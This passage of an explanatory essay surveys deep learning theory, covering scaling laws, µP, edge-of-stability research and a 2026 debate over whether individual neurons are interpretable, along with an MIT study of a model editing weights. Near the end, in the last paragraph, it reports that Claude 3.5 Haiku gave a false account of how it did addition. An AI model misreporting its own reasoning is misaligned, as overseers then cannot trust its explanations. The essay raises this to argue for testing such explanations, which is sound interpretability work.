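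The table applies it to two models from DeepMind that needed roughly the same amount of computing to train.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

A loss of L means that the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among e^L equally likely tokens. That number is about 7.4 for Gopher and 7.2 for Chinchilla, and it would still be 6.2 for a perfect predictor. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests with a quarter of the weights, even though the difference between their numbers is small.

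The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between weights and tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so adding 1% to the weights means giving up about 1% of the tokens. That lowers the size term by about 0.35% and raises the data term by about 0.37%. At the best size these changes cancel, which happens when the two terms are nearly equal. Gopher's data term was more than twice its size term, so the model was too big for its data. For the computation used to train Gopher, the formula gives 72 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per weight. Engineers usually round this to 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio hardly changes with the amount of computation because α and β are nearly the same.

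For ten times the computing, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the weights but only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 3.2 times as much of each. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Meanwhile, several companies had trained enormous models on only about 300 billion tokens. The 2020 curves were real regularities, but without a theory to explain them, nobody could see that they depended on the schedule.

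### The correction, and the missing exponents

The 2022 formula also had a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered about 240 of the original results from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The formula's original constants fitted these results badly and implied training on about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, the figure their other two methods supported.

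The program that fitted the five constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, as one of the original researchers confirmed. Printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 introduced a further error, adding about 13% to the data term for a typical data set. The published margins of error had been a warning sign, because margins that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. Even the corrected constants are uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value, and DeepMind never released the raw results, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026).

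*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models improve more slowly than the formula predicts in very long training runs. This matters because companies now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this practice wastes some computing during training but produces a model that needs less to run.

The constants predict the loss well over a wide range, but nobody can derive them in realistic settings, and Simon and colleagues say that we still do not know why the loss follows a power law at all. The popular idea that networks inherit the power law from text can't be the whole explanation. Text is full of power laws (for example, the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common one), but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also found power laws in networks trained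 on random walks over graphs, where the data had no obvious power law to inherit.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest to deriving an exponent. They consider a model that is limited only by its amount of training text, P tokens, and start from two measurable properties of text:

- Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. With n tokens of context, the remaining avoidable uncertainty is proportional to n^(−γ).
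- Tokens that are further apart are less strongly correlated. At a distance of n, the correlation is proportional to n^(−κ).

In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the true correlation is stronger than that, so its useful context extends to about P^(1/2κ) tokens. Substituting this distance for n in the first property gives

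avoidable loss ∝ P^(−γ/2κ)

If κ were 1, a hundred times as much text would let the model use ten times as much context. The researchers measured a γ of 0.325 for a collection of short machine-written stories, and at that value the added context would cut the avoidable loss by about half.

The predicted exponents closely matched the results of training small transformers on those stories and on Wikipedia articles, with no constants left to adjust. But the theory covers the effect of data, not model size, and assumes that a network quickly learns everything within its useful context. The researchers also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, because counting long contexts directly is impossible. Simon and colleagues regard this as progress, but say that no theory can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings.

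### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The learning rate is the size of the steps in gradient descent, and a bad choice can ruin a training run. Trying several rates on a huge model is too expensive, so engineers would like to find the best one on a small model and use it on the large one. With the usual set-up, this often fails.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain why with a network that has one input, n hidden neurons with no nonlinear function, and one output:

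f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x

In the usual set-up, each u starts at around 1 in size and each v at around 1/√n, with random signs. The products uv mostly cancel, so their sum, which is the network's output, is around 1 whatever the value of n. But a training step changes each v in proportion to its own u, by θu, which adds θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) to the output. Squares are never negative, so these terms don't cancel, and the output changes by about θn. For the same θ, one step therefore changes the output of a network with 8,192 neurons 32 times as much as that of a network with 256.

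Dividing every learning rate by n would prevent this, but the network would behave like the infinitely wide ones described by the neural tangent kernel, which don't learn features. The *maximal update parameterisation*, or µP, gives each layer its own starting size and learning rate. In the example, each v starts at around 1/n, and µP divides the learning rate by n for the v's and multiplies it by n for the u's. Each layer's update then changes the output by about θ at any width, and the network still learns features.

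To test this, the researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, varying the width from 256 to 8,192 neurons. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about ten, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly on the widest one. With µP, the best rate stayed nearly constant, and the best rate for a width of 128 was also best for 8,192. Transformers trained on text behaved the same way.

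They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 of that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the training. Some settings, such as weight decay and dropout, don't transfer. The evidence that the others transfer across changes in depth or batch size came only from experiments.

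In *Learning mechanics*, an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his work, Simon compared the method to testing a small model of a bridge. The test is informative only if engineers know how the strength of materials changes with scale. Simon said the method was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its ideas are now part of how people scale up models. The theory describes what happens as width becomes infinite and doesn't yet fully explain why transfer works so well at ordinary widths.

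### The edge of stability

The learning rate also affects the path that training takes. On a simple parabola with loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS at every step. If η is 0.01 and S is 150, x halves in size and changes sign each time. If S is 250, x goes from 1 to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4, and keeps growing in size. Gradient descent converges only when S is below 2/η, which is 200 here.

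A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest of these curvatures is its *sharpness*. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness usually doesn't stay below 2/η during training, where η is the learning rate. The traditional theory of why training works relies on the sharpness staying below that value.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, an image transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness rose until it passed 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then swung back and forth by growing amounts, as they would on the parabola, and the loss went up. But the network then moved to a region where the sharpness was below 200, and the swings died down. This cycle kept repeating, and the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call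 this regime the *edge of stability*.

Training recovers because the swings reduce the curvature that caused them. The loss surface is like a ravine that is narrow in some places and wide in others. When the weights are a distance x from the ravine's floor, the wall adds ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the curvature across the ravine. S is lower where the ravine is wider, so gradient descent also pushes the weights along the ravine towards the wider part. This push is proportional to x², which is positive on both walls, so it doesn't cancel as the weights bounce from side to side.

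Cohen and colleagues averaged out the swings to get a smooth path, the *central flow*. When the weights are swinging in only one direction, it is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The first part is ordinary gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The second is a penalty on curvature that isn't in the training objective. Its strength depends on σ², the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so the researchers didn't have to fit it to the data. That value correctly predicted the size of the swings. The central flow also stayed close to the real path of the weights, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away.

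This work, presented at a conference in 2025, is among the most precise results in the theory of deep learning. It explains training but offers no shortcut, because computing the flow still requires the network, the data and the gradients. The derivation is informal and assumes that every step uses the whole training set, whereas large models are trained on small random batches. It also doesn't explain why the sharpness rises in the first place. Research on these questions continues, for example in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026). It is also unclear whether networks in flatter regions generalise better. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests that flatness may only tend to accompany some deeper property that improves generalisation.

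### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, because training moves a model through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through physical space. They offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as those with no nonlinear functions.
- Networks often become easier to analyse as their size approaches infinity. Many theorists suspect that real networks approximate infinite ones, much as the grid in a weather simulation approximates continuous air.
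- Some coarse measurements obey simple laws, including the scaling laws and the edge of stability.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different settings. µP does this for width, and another rule connects the learning rate with the batch size. Doubling both and halving the number of steps often leaves training almost unchanged.
- Very different networks behave alike. When image generators with different architectures start from the same random noise, they can produce nearly identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of image models.

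The work on settings seems to me the strongest of these, because it has produced predictions that engineers can test and use. The solvable networks are mostly too simple for practical use, and a scaling law without a derivation still needs a theory to explain it. The evidence for similarity is mixed. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence depends on how one measures similarity, and Zhong and colleagues had found that even networks trained on the same sums could add in different ways.

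Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity", since researchers can see every part of the process. In Paul Humphreys's sense, though, that complexity is what makes training opaque. Complete access does not guarantee an explanation, as Jonas and Kording showed with a microprocessor, but it does make it easy to find out when a theory is wrong.

In the proposed division of labour, learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. Learning mechanics would describe training and coarse averages mathematically, while mechanistic interpretability would identify particular features and circuits and what they mean. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at once, and a theory of training might show when this is true. Their discoveries, such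 as the waves found in networks trained to add, in turn give theorists something to explain.

The paper also gives a reason for keeping the two apart, one that Lillicrap and Kording would agree with. People turned to deep learning because nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values.

### Objections and replies

The first of the five objections the paper answers is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades and might have found it by now if one existed. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have worked well only recently, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points show that it is too early to give up, but they could also be true of a field that was making no progress. Central flows and µP are a better answer, since both made numerical predictions that could have been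 wrong.

Another objection is that theorists understand only systems far simpler than a chatbot. The reply is that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. I find this convincing for learning rates, where a calculation about a toy network led to a method that works on large ones. It is less convincing for scaling laws, which the paper also cites, because engineers found those by measurement, not from theory.

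Some people object that a theory of individual updates is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which they think is what matters. Simon and colleagues answer that scientists should study models at several levels, including a "psychology" of their capabilities, personality and goals. This is a reason to study the lower level, but it doesn't show that the lower level will ever explain the higher ones. Biologists can use physics because chemistry connects the two, and nobody has yet built a comparable connection between individual updates and high-level behaviour.

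The paper argues that we need theories of both data and deep learning, in reply to the suggestion that only a theory of data is missing. I think experiments support this. The random-label experiment showed that the data matters, and the clock and pizza networks showed that the network matters too. The work on text statistics is a start on a theory of data, but in *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in the field writes that they have yet to see a satisfying one.

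The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in breakthroughs for some time, and that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems. The forecast about human experts is the weakest part of this reply, because a theory's value doesn't depend on who finds it. The point about oversight would hold even if an AI discovered everything. That point is a reason to prefer theories people can understand, but it doesn't show that oversight requires this one.

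### Criticism since April 2026

The fullest criticism is LawrenceC's *Quick Paper Review*, posted on LessWrong soon after the paper appeared. LawrenceC thinks the paper makes a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. LawrenceC argues that the field has so far mostly explained things people already knew and has had little practical benefit apart from µP, which someone could have found by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers had also told LawrenceC that these theories have not been useful in practice for large language models.

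That conflicts with what Simon told Imbue about µTransfer, the method of copying settings between µP models. Both accounts rely on what people have heard from colleagues, and companies rarely publish their training methods, so it is hard to tell who is right. The two accounts may also describe different things, since an engineer can use a scaling rule every day without knowing the theorems behind it. Days later, LawrenceC conceded that the verdict had been a bit harsh, after learning that µP came from an older line of research on very wide networks and was not one person's isolated success. LawrenceC still thought it far from established that a theory would explain why large networks generalise or which features they learn.

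A reader of the review argued instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best language models, the important complexity is probably in the data. LawrenceC answered that a rock doesn't generalise however much data it gets, so the learning process must matter too.

Jeffares and van der Schaar's complaint about explaining curiosities for their own sake mostly doesn't apply to scaling laws and learning rates, because engineers have to deal with both whenever they train a large model.

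### What the weights mean

LawrenceC's most important objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues mostly accept this. They want to describe some aspects of the final weights and define "feature" precisely, but they leave questions of meaning to interpretability. Their title is broader than these aims, since many people would expect a scientific theory of deep learning to explain what a trained network does.

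A theory of training could still explain much about the kinds of solution that networks find. It might explain why a network that adds modulo 113 puts the numbers on circles, and why it uses about five circles. But the choice of frequencies is arbitrary, so to find out which ones a particular network used, someone would have to examine the network or repeat its training from the same random start.

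The same problem arises with facts. Suppose a researcher swapped "Paris" and "Rome" everywhere in a training set and trained a second model on the result. Apart from chance, the two models would have the same loss, the same best learning rate and the same sharpness throughout training, because a network starts with no preference for either name. No law in this section distinguishes the two models, although the second would answer that Rome is the capital of France. Asking for the capital would be enough to tell them apart, but a researcher would have to examine each model's weights and activations to find out how it gets from "France" to its answer.

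## The dispute over whether neurons were readable all along, 2020 to 2026

Neurons are the obvious parts to look at when examining a network's weights and activations, because the architecture already separates them and each one produces a single number. After 2020, many researchers gave up on single neurons, largely because of evidence from one image recogniser, and turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped find that evidence said he and his colleagues had misread it.

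### A neuron for cats and cars

The image recogniser was InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in the same network in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog detectors. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer.

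Superposition seemed to explain all this. If it was the cause, the groupings were arbitrary, and cats could just as well have shared a neuron with teapots. A label such as "cats and cars" would be true but would not help anyone understand how the network works.

Neurons in language models looked no more readable. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. That year, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model on how readable they were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

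The post's main point is that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store two features, "cat" as the activations (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are only as many features as neurons, and the features' directions are perpendicular, so nothing is in superposition. So the cat-and-car neuron did not prove superposition, though superposition was the leading explanation for it.

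### The neuron's new label

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability and stands to gain if people believe that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's CEO, Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

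On the new reading, 4e:55 detects a V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars both have. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. Researchers often study an image neuron by generating a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. They start with noise and use gradients to adjust the pixels, much as training adjusts weights. But this procedure takes shortcuts, and ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur tend to appear in the pictures, so viewers took 4e:55 for an animal neuron.

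The team constrained the procedure so that the artificial pictures activated the network as real photographs do. They also looked at what suppresses the neuron most. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

"V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" because it also covers the flames and the fireboat. The label still needs careful testing, because people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The curve-detector study had dealt with this problem by using artificial curves and blind sorting.

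Cammarata also withdraws the car-and-dog circuit. If the network had stored the car feature among dog neurons, later neurons would have to recover it from the combined pattern, and he says none do. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team traced the circuit and cut its connections one at a time. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides. Cars and dogs both fit that description, so the signal goes on to later circuits for each. Cammarata says he knows of no other published circuit that shows one feature stored among another's neurons, as this one seemed to.

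### Recursive generalisation

Many neurons do respond to a strange mixture of things, and Cammarata attributes most of these mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalisation*. A neuron starts by responding to one thing, and during training it spreads to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knew only about "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron was arbitrary.

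Leiphone gives an example from images in which a neuron for fields of yellow rapeseed comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

A chain this long could connect almost anything to anything, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence. Watching a neuron during training gives much better evidence because it shows which response came first. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. A neuron's history explains why it responds to both rapeseed and broccoli, but the next layer receives only a number, which doesn't indicate which of the two is in the picture. The computation on one photograph can therefore be as hard to follow as if the neuron had responded to both from the start.

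If a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that single neurons will respond to unrelated things, while Cammarata predicts that each neuron will cover a broader category. To test this, his team retrained InceptionV1 with one early layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. According to Leiphone, all ten neurons were still readable, and one did the work of ten curve detectors for different directions.

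Curves are an easy case because "curve in any direction" is a natural broader category. Cammarata's other experiment is more convincing because it includes the late layers, where the categories are as different as dogs and cars. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

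The improvements to InceptionV1 are like those engineers have made since 2014 to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but with the better architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became "easily interpretable", compared with almost none before. That label is a judgement about whether a neuron's responses make sense, and it depends partly on the new way of making pictures. Nobody has written the whole network by hand, as Olah did for the curve detectors. But the change is large, and it adds to the evidence that the training recipe affects how readable the weights are. Cammarata says it is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

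### Counting the jobs of a neuron

For language models, Cammarata's numbers refer to *poles*. A neuron in many current models computes its activation from two weighted sums of its inputs x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost 0. The first factor, SiLU(g·x), acts as a gate, and the second, u·x, can be positive or negative. If g·x is 4, the gate is about 3.9, so the activation is about 7.9 when u·x is 2 and about −7.9 when u·x is −2. The neuron adds its output to the model's running state when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. Each sign is a pole, and the two poles may have different functions.

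From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

These numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool reported that it also had unrelated jobs. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score for how clean a network is, and says he restored one only because early readers wanted a rough number.

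The jump from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 therefore doesn't measure progress on one scale, because the two figures come from different models and different tests. The first is the share of neurons for which a short explanation could predict most of the variation in activation. The second is the share of poles whose activations, especially the strong ones, seem to belong together, which is a much easier standard to meet.

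### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model divided into experts. For each token, every layer selects experts that contain 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations in each layer and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

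This means that on any one token, most of the effect comes from relatively few neurons. Different tokens need different neurons, so no one could delete the same 92% for every token. The researchers call the damage modest, but 2.9% isn't negligible. The scaling formula puts the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla only 1.3% apart, yet Chinchilla was clearly the better model. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ.

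To find out what each neuron does, the researchers next traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by their role in these circuits. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second role related to tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

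AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in these ways:

- Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulation in place of a deleted neuron undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
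- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass because random text seldom mentions Colorado or any other state. High accuracy on it is also less impressive when the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the prediction is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, it will correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 495. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. Writing a text that activates the neuron more strongly than any earlier text is especially good evidence, because the description has to work on something new.

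Researchers outside Goodfire have also returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits.

### The same test on 23 models

The 2.9% came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, six of them divided into experts. The group allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, because the models grew much faster than the share fell.

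| Family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The falling share is some evidence that neurons are natural units, since a model that spread every computation evenly over all its neurons would need nearly all of them. But the growing number makes a computation harder for a person to follow. For a single token, reading 286,000 labels at one per second would take more than three days.

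The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, a block of neurons that the model uses for every token and that Goodfire had left intact. Counting this block raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

A component called the router selects which experts process each token, and this can make a neuron look more selective than it is. If a neuron responds to any capital city but the router sends it only text about France, it will look like a neuron for Paris. In two models with experts, the group sorted the same tokens by similarity instead of by router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much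 less on which token is being processed. It plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

### What the critics said

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes some enthusiastic reactions to the essay, including one researcher's view that it was a major moment in scientific history, and three sceptical ones. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but said it did little to change the overall outlook for interpretability.

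Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's first point is weaker now that the companion paper has reported measurements, though these cover how neurons behave now, not how they developed. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A researcher could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still be unable to explain almost anything the model does. Researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a model's workings people understand, so 0.01% is best read as "very little".

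Combinations of neurons may matter a good deal. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The most important components captured more of what the network does than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could attribute this result to AlexNet's old architecture, which dates from 2012, but not the results of *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), which studied language models including Llama 3.1. Groups of neurons that fire together were better than sparse autoencoder features for steering what these models write, and related features reused some of the same combinations.

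Even if neurons are readable, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a running state of only a few thousand numbers. If they write more than a few thousand distinct concepts, the directions of those concepts have to overlap there, as in the pentagon network.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different problem. People took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tested. A description that an agent writes after studying ordinary text may be accurate for ordinary text and wrong for the unusual prompt that causes trouble. Goodfire's record-breaking texts are a partial answer, because they go beyond the collection. But they show that the neuron responds to what the description names,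 and not that it responds to nothing else.

### Whether labels explain a computation

Suppose that all these problems disappear and every neuron has a correct label. The XOR network shows what would still be missing. One hidden neuron, h₁, counts the inputs that are on, and the other, h₂, detects when both are on. These labels are exactly right for the four possible inputs. Now leave both neurons alone and change only the weights that lead to the output:

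| Output | What the network computes |
|---|---|
| h₁ − 2·h₂ | Whether exactly one input is on |
| h₁ − h₂ | Whether at least one input is on |
| h₂ | Whether both inputs are on |
| h₁ | How many inputs are on |

The hidden neurons have the same labels in all four networks, so the labels can't explain what any of the networks computes. Adding each neuron's effect on the output to its label helps, but isn't enough. In both of the first two networks, h₁ raises the output and h₂ lowers it, so only the sizes of the weights distinguish "exactly one" from "at least one".

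The same gap appears in language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", both when the question is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged only by its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same in both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

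Their result supports Cammarata's view that neurons are more orderly than they look, but also shows that a label based on inputs can leave out what matters. Automated descriptions of all 458,752 of this model's neurons have existed since 2024, but nobody claims that they explain the model.

Even accurate accounts of neurons' inputs and outputs may not fully explain a network. Both teams that studied the small rearrangement networks described the individual neurons correctly, but neither knew exactly how the neurons worked together to produce the answer.

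A direct test would replace many neurons with their descriptions at once. Nanda and colleagues did this successfully with most of the neurons in their addition network. Goodfire's 73% comes from simulating one neuron at a time while the rest of the model runs normally. If every simulation is somewhat wrong, the errors could accumulate from layer to layer, as they did when Gross and colleagues tried to write compact proofs. Neuron labels also don't explain attention, which determines what information each neuron receives.

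Labels still make the remaining work easier. Someone who knows that h₁ counts and h₂ detects pairs will understand the XOR network within a minute of seeing its output weights. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that most of them represented related concepts. So a person may be able to read a piece of knowledge even if it is spread across many neurons.

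*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped to show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it.

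### Language models that read weights

Another AI may be able to combine hundreds of thousands of labels for every token, which no person can do. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. Without tools, Astra processed 17,253 numbers and correctly identified, with 99% stated confidence, that the network played the arcade game Breakout. The researchers wrote that such abilities go "well past what we'd expect from humans".

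*GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes more of the tests. Astra could predict whether an image generator would draw circles, squares or triangles. It could identify from the middle layers of small language models whether they had learned Python, English or Japanese in Roman letters. It also found an attention head that copies earlier text.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argued that a good human researcher could do all of this. The network's inputs have labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input corresponds to a square of the game's grid. Goedecke's code shows that the first layer connects a 10-by-10 grid with five kinds of content to 32 neurons, so 16,000 weights, or 93% of the total, attach directly to labelled squares. Three lines of Python turn them into a map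 of the squares the network weights most heavily. For Breakout, the map of the player is a horizontal line at the bottom, and for Pac-Man the map shows the maze.

So the task is much easier than "reading 17,253 numbers" suggests, although Astra notably did the arithmetic without running any code. Its answer, "It plays Breakout", is also only a label for the whole network. That describes what the network does, which is the top of David Marr's three levels, but not how the network does it.

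Astra also changed weights. In one test, a network trained by a standard method for about a billion steps drove a small car straight at an obstacle and got stuck in all 256 trials. Astra received the weights, a description of the scene and an example of a failure, and edited the network so that the car backed up and jumped over the obstacle. In another test, Astra wrote small game-playing networks from scratch, and these beat networks trained for 100 million steps. For very small games, Astra can therefore write a network without training it, which was Lillicrap and Kording's test of understanding. But whoever writes a network starts with a purpose for each weight, so this doesn't show that weights from training are equally readable.

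In the result that attracted the most attention, Astra changed 131,072 of the 800 million weights (0.016%) in the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, without any training. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled.

The Qwen model tended to get stuck in loops when it reasoned at length, as its documentation warns, and when it looped it never reached an answer. Astra fixed that fault without teaching the model any mathematics, which explains why the model also did better on a test of instructions. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026), an audit found that changing the model's settings also recovers much of the lost performance.

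In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised the researchers for releasing complete logs but pointed out that their eight experiments vary in strength. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems the researchers designed themselves. Random guessing would match three networks to three labels correctly one time in six.

The Qwen repair is the most interesting result for this dispute because Astra found a fault in weights that nobody had designed and fixed it by changing very few of them. If weights were hopelessly tangled, small deliberate edits should seldom help. A higher score shows that the edit worked, but Astra's reason for making it could still be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it did addition, so people would have to test Astra's explanations just as they test their own.
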